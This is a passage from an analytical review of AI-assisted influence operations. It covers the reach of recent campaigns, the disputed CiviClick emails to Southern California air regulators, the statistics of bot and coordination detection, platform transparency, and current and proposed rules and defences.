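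The study also cannot establish cause and effect, because nobody assigned exposure at random, and it covers only Twitter posts, not Facebook or the hacking of Democratic emails. It is an imperfect test of false majorities too. Most exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts, so many users saw someone they had chosen to follow repeating a message rather than a crowd of strangers. Schroeder and colleagues add that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, which a survey about issues and candidates would not capture. They think the operation was limited partly by its reliance on human labour, and that AI could remove that limit. They may be right about cost and speed, but exposure was concentrated among people who already agreed, and more posts would not by themselves change that.

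DiResta (2026) notes that the question also remains open for AI-assisted campaigns in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, a review of how AI is changing influence operations.

### How far recent operations spread

For most operations there is no survey, and analysts estimate reach with the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. Content is in Category One if it stays in one community on one platform. It is in Category Two if it appears on several platforms but doesn't spread beyond the operation's own accounts, or if it spreads among real users on only one platform. It reaches Category Three when it spreads among real users on several platforms, Category Four when mainstream media carry it, Category Five when celebrities amplify it, and Category Six when it leads to a policy response or a call for violence.

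Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report:

| Operation | Category | Evidence of spread |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio content, Central African Republic | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets |
| Iranian state-aligned institutions | Three | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards carried it on several platforms |
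| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Three | Matching videos on several platforms |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | Three | Activity on several platforms |
| LKM Company's false news sites | Two | Its own sites and matching accounts |
| Malaysian election platform | Two | Several platforms, no spread into real communities |
| People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran | Two | Its own media and amplifier accounts |
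| Kenyan tweets | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |

The unrated case involved four people writing for Russian state media. One post that Anthropic could match had about 2,000 views, and other material was read out on air. Across all nine cases, most of the content got little or no real engagement, and the widest reach came from state broadcasters that already had an audience. The radio station in the Central African Republic could reach its listeners without faking popular support.

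Some of the ratings are debatable. The Bangladeshi operation got a Three, but Anthropic found no evidence that its videos had reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them, so a Two seems to fit Nimmo's definitions better. The low ratings partly reflect how early Anthropic caught several of the operations, so the table is a poor guide to how far undetected campaigns spread.

The scale measures reach, not persuasion, so a post that millions of people see and ignore can rank above one that changes a hundred people's opinions. It also doesn't suit messages to officials well, because a campaign aimed at a regulator needs to reach only the few officials who will vote on the decision.

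### The Southern California air quality vote

A recent campaign targeted the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 the board considered two rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electricity. Manufacturers would have had to raise the electric share of their sales to 30% by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and pay a fee on each gas appliance. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. It usually gets only a handful of comments on an agenda item, but this time it got more than 20,000 emails opposing the proposal. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

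Public records later showed that the emails had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that called itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform." The *Los Angeles Times* first reported the story, and GovTech republished the article as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. That headline overstates the article, which says that the messages "may have swayed" the board and that it is not clear how the campaign used AI.

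Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies. The firm's clients include Sempra, whose subsidiary Southern California Gas opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

The district's staff contacted 172 of the named senders to check that they had written. Five replied. Two confirmed their messages, and three said they knew nothing about them. Staff also found an email thanking the district's own executive officer for opposing one of his agency's rules, and several messages under different names from a single CiviClick address, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

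The three denials show a problem, but the share of the 20,000 messages that lacked consent is unknown. Even if the five people were a random sample of all the senders, three out of five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably were not a random sample, because people who discover that someone has used their name have more reason to reply. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

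CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If so, 20,000 messages would be a response rate of about 4%. He denies that the company used AI in this campaign but confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Plummer, whose organisation supported the rules, is "highly skeptical" of the denial. Klink said the campaign had educated residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board.

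There is also no proof that the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he sells this kind of work, which gave him a reason to say so. The board was under other pressure too. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Still, even a small influence could have mattered, because the result was 7–5 and one changed vote would have produced a tie.

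In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Nobody had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote that month. The officials' letter, sent by the Sierra Club, also covered emails to San Francisco Bay Area air regulators through a similar platform, Speak4. At least ten people named as senders of those emails said they had not consented. Chevron gave $150,000 to a group accused of using AI in the Bay Area dispute, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). The group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying the rules. In North Carolina, county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, which CiviClick had also handled, and found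 that the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

California already requires automated accounts to disclose that they are bots when they try to influence people on political or commercial matters, but that law does not mention AI. Senate Bill 1159, which State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced in February 2026, would let public agencies ignore comments generated by AI and specify that an AI system is not a "member of the public." If Clevinger is telling the truth about the Southern California emails, the bill would not have applied to them, and the question would be whether the people named had agreed to send them.

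## How coordination is detected and what is done about it

The Southern California air quality district checked the emails it had received by writing to some of the people named on them. A platform with hundreds of millions of accounts can't do that routinely, so it has to infer from behaviour whether an account is genuine. Investigators can judge a single account, judge a single text, or look for links between accounts.

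### Judging one account or one text

Tools that judge accounts use traits such as age, posting rate and number of followers. Even an accurate tool flags many real accounts as fake, because most accounts are real. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 accounts are fake, and a tool catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real accounts. It correctly flags 9,000 accounts and wrongly flags 49,500, so only about 15% of its flags are right. For at least half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of real accounts.

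Errors like these complicate a long dispute over how many bots there are. Twitter used to tell investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of the daily users who could be shown advertisements. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), Varol, Ferrara and colleagues estimated that 9–15% of active English-language accounts were bots. Elon Musk suggested 20% or more while trying to get out of buying the company in 2022. The figures partly count different things, since Twitter's leaves out software that posts without opening the app and so sees no advertisements.

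Researchers also disagree about the tools. Many published counts relied on Botometer, an Indiana University tool that scored Twitter accounts on how bot-like they looked. *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tracked its scores for 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or people. The scores were imprecise, especially for German accounts, and varied over three months. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-Based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) reviewed hundreds of accounts that earlier studies had counted as bots and found none that they accepted as a social bot. Botometer's developers have warned against using a score alone to decide whether an account is a bot, but adding up thousands of scores doesn't remove the errors. Even a perfect bot detector would miss sockpuppets, because people run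 them.

Detecting that a text is AI-generated doesn't show that the opinion in it is fake, because many real people use LLMs to translate or tidy up their posts. Operators' careless mistakes are better evidence than writing style. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses leaked prompt instructions and repeated text to reconstruct how an AI-driven campaign produced its material, much as the model's stray notes showed when DC Weekly switched to an LLM.

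### Looking for links between accounts

Network detection looks for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021) set out a general version in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. It has four steps:

1. Describe each account by the links and hashtags it shares, the wording of its posts and the times at which it posts.
2. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. If two accounts have each shared 20 links, 5 of them the same, they have 5 out of 35 different links in common, a similarity of 14%.
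3. Keep only the pairs that are too similar for chance to be a likely explanation.
4. Join those pairs into a network and look for clusters, groups in which most accounts connect to each other.

The third step needs a strict threshold. Suppose two independent accounts have a 1% chance of matching on each of 20 links. The probability of five or more matches is

P(at least 5) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 20,

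which comes to about 1.4 in a million. That sounds safe, but 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so about 68 pairs would match by luck. Requiring six matches cuts this to about 2. Clusters help too, because lucky pairs are mostly scattered, whereas 30 accounts sharing the same links would form 435 pairs, all joined together.

Real activists also look coordinated, because they read the same newsletters and share the same petition on the day it appears. If two activists have a 5% chance of matching on each link instead of 1%, about 129,000 of the 50 million pairs reach five matches, even though every account is real. Investigators can give less weight to popular links and more to obscure ones, but similarity alone can't show whether accounts are hiding who runs them.

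*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* compared campaigns across several continents and found remarkably similar patterns, which it attributes to weak motivation. Paid agents don't care about the cause, so they put little time into distinctive personas or varied behaviour, and this may make fake campaigns stand out. The explanation fits troll farms well but LLMs less well, because operators can use a model to vary personas with almost no effort. A campaign still has to push a common message, though, which leaves some trace.

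AI-generated variation mainly makes shared wording a less reliable sign of coordination. Fifty comments can blame data centres for higher electricity bills without sharing a sentence. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues found in *Lost in Transformation* that simple similarity measures no longer capture such campaigns. Software can compare meanings instead, but this also groups real people who make the same complaint. Links, timing and re-shares are less affected. In the University of Southern California simulation, for example, the campaign's agents mostly re-shared one another's posts.

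Grimme (*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, *PLOS ONE*, November 2026) combined text detection with a search for groups. Grimme planted GPT-written messages in real social media data and compared several detectors. The best was RoBERTa, an older language model that can be trained to classify text. Grimme then added up its results by user, time window and topic, which recovered clear patterns from the simulated campaigns.

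Adding up results across a topic's posts helps because random errors tend to average out. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts, a topic with 200 human posts should produce about 10 flags, so 40 would be a strong sign of something unusual. But errors may not be random. A topic that attracts formulaic posts or people writing in a second language could produce many false flags.

The method detected increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 US presidential election, across users, time windows and topics. Nobody knows which of those posts an LLM wrote, so this result is less certain than the one from planted messages. A detector that does well on GPT text may do worse on text from other models. Even if the increase is real, some of it could come from ordinary supporters who used ChatGPT to write their posts.

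### What gave two operations away

LKM Company, the French agency behind the false news sites, did little to vary the sites' publication times. On 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Real newspapers also publish the same wire story within minutes, so publication times alone prove little. Anthropic also found that the agency had registered the sites' domains within ten weeks and created most of its commenting accounts in June and July of that year. The strongest clue was the shared hosting, which connected the supposedly independent sites to a single operator account.

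A Chinese campaign against American data centres shows how easily people can misread such findings. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described a group of ChatGPT users who had asked for comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity prices. Accounts that were probably fake posted them on X beside links to real news stories. OpenAI judged that the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients.

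On 27 August, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Only 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy policy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). At least two of X's example images had already appeared in OpenAI's report, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026), so the two announcements are not fully independent evidence of a large campaign.

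Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, then looked for the posts in an archive of suspended accounts. He searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 of the accounts, none with any engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. X's announcement about the posts had 3.2 million views.

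Opposition to data centres is also much larger than the campaign. University of Pennsylvania surveys found that 61% of Americans opposed new ones in their area in early August, up 12 points since February and March. The posts Linvill found were older than both surveys, so they are unlikely to have caused the rise. In Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), Ben Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations at OpenAI, says, "The debate existed already."

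Woolley told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese data-centre propaganda came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building the centres. That is a good reason to check the companies' claims, though OpenAI concluded that the campaign failed, which doesn't help anyone who wants to blame China for the opposition. Some outside evidence comes from Graphika, a social media research firm, which linked 119 fake accounts on ten platforms to Spamouflage, a Chinese state-affiliated operation, according to Vero Patriot's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026). Those accounts had also posted about AI and data centres.

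### Who can see what

An AI company can see what its users intend. OpenAI had the data-centre group's prompts, written in Simplified Chinese, and work reports that the operators had asked ChatGPT to edit. One report, which no platform would have seen, discussed how to build trustworthy personas on Facebook. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, has no records of its own on what happens to a post after it is published.

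A platform has records of views, logins, device details and IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. These records can place a network of accounts in China without showing who pays for it. Outside researchers lack them but can follow a campaign from one platform to another, as DiResta explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. The best investigations therefore need both kinds of evidence, but the companies do not always share what they have.

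AI companies cannot see how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models, so the people OpenAI caught using ChatGPT may not be typical. A fall in the cases that AI companies report would therefore not prove that there were fewer campaigns. Platforms could still see the accounts, the links between them and the timing of their activity.

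### What platforms publish and what they have cut

Twitter used to let outsiders check its work. In October 2022, the day before Musk bought it, the company gave researchers tweets from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. DiResta's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that 84% of the 705,864 tweets had no likes. The observatory published more than 70 analyses of this kind between 2019 and 2024.

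By early 2024 X had largely withdrawn from arrangements for companies to share information about influence networks. The Stanford team found that accounts Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China, were still active on X. DiResta says political pressure then closed the observatory. X still removes accounts, but in its August announcement it did not name them, give their reach or describe what the other 199,800 had posted. DiResta worked on the research that politicians attacked, so she has a personal stake in this argument, but X's announcement supports her complaint.

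The other large platforms have published more, mostly as summaries. Meta's threat report for the first quarter of 2025 described networks from China, Iran and Romania. TikTok's reports give the number of accounts and followers in each network it removes, and Google's bulletins give the number of YouTube channels it closes. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the posts.

In August 2024 Meta also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see how posts spread. Its replacement is open to approved academic and non-profit researchers but excludes most newsrooms. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme, which assessed claims and was never a way to find fake accounts.

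### Rules in force

Four sets of rules bear directly on fake engagement or undisclosed AI accounts in December 2026:

| Rule | Applies since | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | August 2023 for the first very large platforms | Platforms must assess and reduce serious risks, including manipulation through fake accounts and automation | Regulates the platform, not the people behind a campaign |
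| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | AI systems that talk to people must disclose that they are AI; providers must mark generated content; publishers must disclose deepfakes and some AI text on public matters | Exempts such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |
| US Federal Trade Commission rule on reviews | October 2024 | Bans fake reviews and knowingly trading in fake followers or views | Covers commercial purposes, not politics |
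| California bot law | July 2019 | Bots must not mislead people about being automated in order to sell something or influence an election vote | Excludes accounts that people largely run by hand |

An amendment in July 2026 gave providers of AI systems already on the market more time to comply with the AI Act's requirement to mark AI-generated content. Marks are also harder to keep in text than in an image file, because an operator can paste or reword the text. California's law covers votes in elections, so it would not apply to automated emails about a regulator's decision.

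The Digital Services Act has had the most effect on outside scrutiny. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data and for selling blue checkmarks without meaningfully verifying who the buyers were. In October the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made data access too difficult. Alliance4Europe's *X-ploitation* argues that X may have breached Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce risks, by leaving Russian networks in place after researchers flagged them. But failing to remove one network is not automatically a breach, because the Act requires reasonable measures rather than perfect detection.

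### Proposed defences

Schroeder and colleagues want to make AI swarm campaigns more expensive and easier to discover, though they do not expect to stop them all. They first propose that platforms continuously scan live traffic for unusual coordination, with public audits of the results. The scanners would look only at behaviour, so nobody would have to judge whether posts are true.

Such a system would still mistake some real movements for fake ones, and a government could use it against platforms or groups it dislikes. To deal with mistakes, Schroeder and colleagues would have companies disclose when they flag an account and let its owner appeal. To limit political control, they suggest enforcing the rules through commercial penalties, such as removing a platform from app stores or advertising markets. The right to appeal is a good safeguard, but the commercial penalties are weaker protection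 against political abuse, because somebody still has to decide which platforms deserve them, and losing access to an app store could hurt a platform more than a fine.

They also propose optional "AI shields" that would label suspicious posts or let users hide them. A wrong label does less harm than a suspension, and scoring posts on the user's device would protect privacy. But with the error rates in the first example, 85% of the labelled accounts would belong to real people. Campaigns could also report their opponents as bots to get them labelled. A shield would need a much higher threshold than 50 suspicious accounts in 1,000, and would probably work better on clusters of accounts than on individual accounts.

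Another proposal is an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would standardise evidence and publish verified incidents. It might have connected the June and August reports on data centres sooner. Such work can attract political opposition, though. In 2020 the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that DiResta helped run, received 15 relevant tips from the US State Department's Global Engagement Center. It considered nine worth sending to platforms, which made their own decisions, but critics still called the arrangement censorship by proxy. Schroeder and colleagues propose that the observatory publish evidence but not impose penalties. That may not stop the accusations, but spreading the work over many institutions would make it harder for one government to shut it down.

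The most direct remedy for inflated numbers of supporters would be proof that each account belongs to a real person. A trusted organisation could verify someone once and issue a cryptographic credential. The platform would learn that the holder is a person, and perhaps that they have no other account there, but not their name. Withholding the name is meant to protect dissidents and whistleblowers, whom identity checks could endanger, but this protection depends on the organisation keeping its records safe. The credential also wouldn't help the millions of people who lack identification.

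Rented identities are harder to deal with, because a person can pass the check and then take money to let a campaign use the account or to post its script. Schroeder and colleagues suggest repeated checks and small subscription fees, which would catch some hijacked accounts and raise costs. At $0.10 per verification code, 1,000 X accounts cost $100. If 1,000 real people each charged $5 to lend their identity, the campaign would pay $5,000. A group with Broadband for America's budget could probably still afford that, though it would deter a student with a script.
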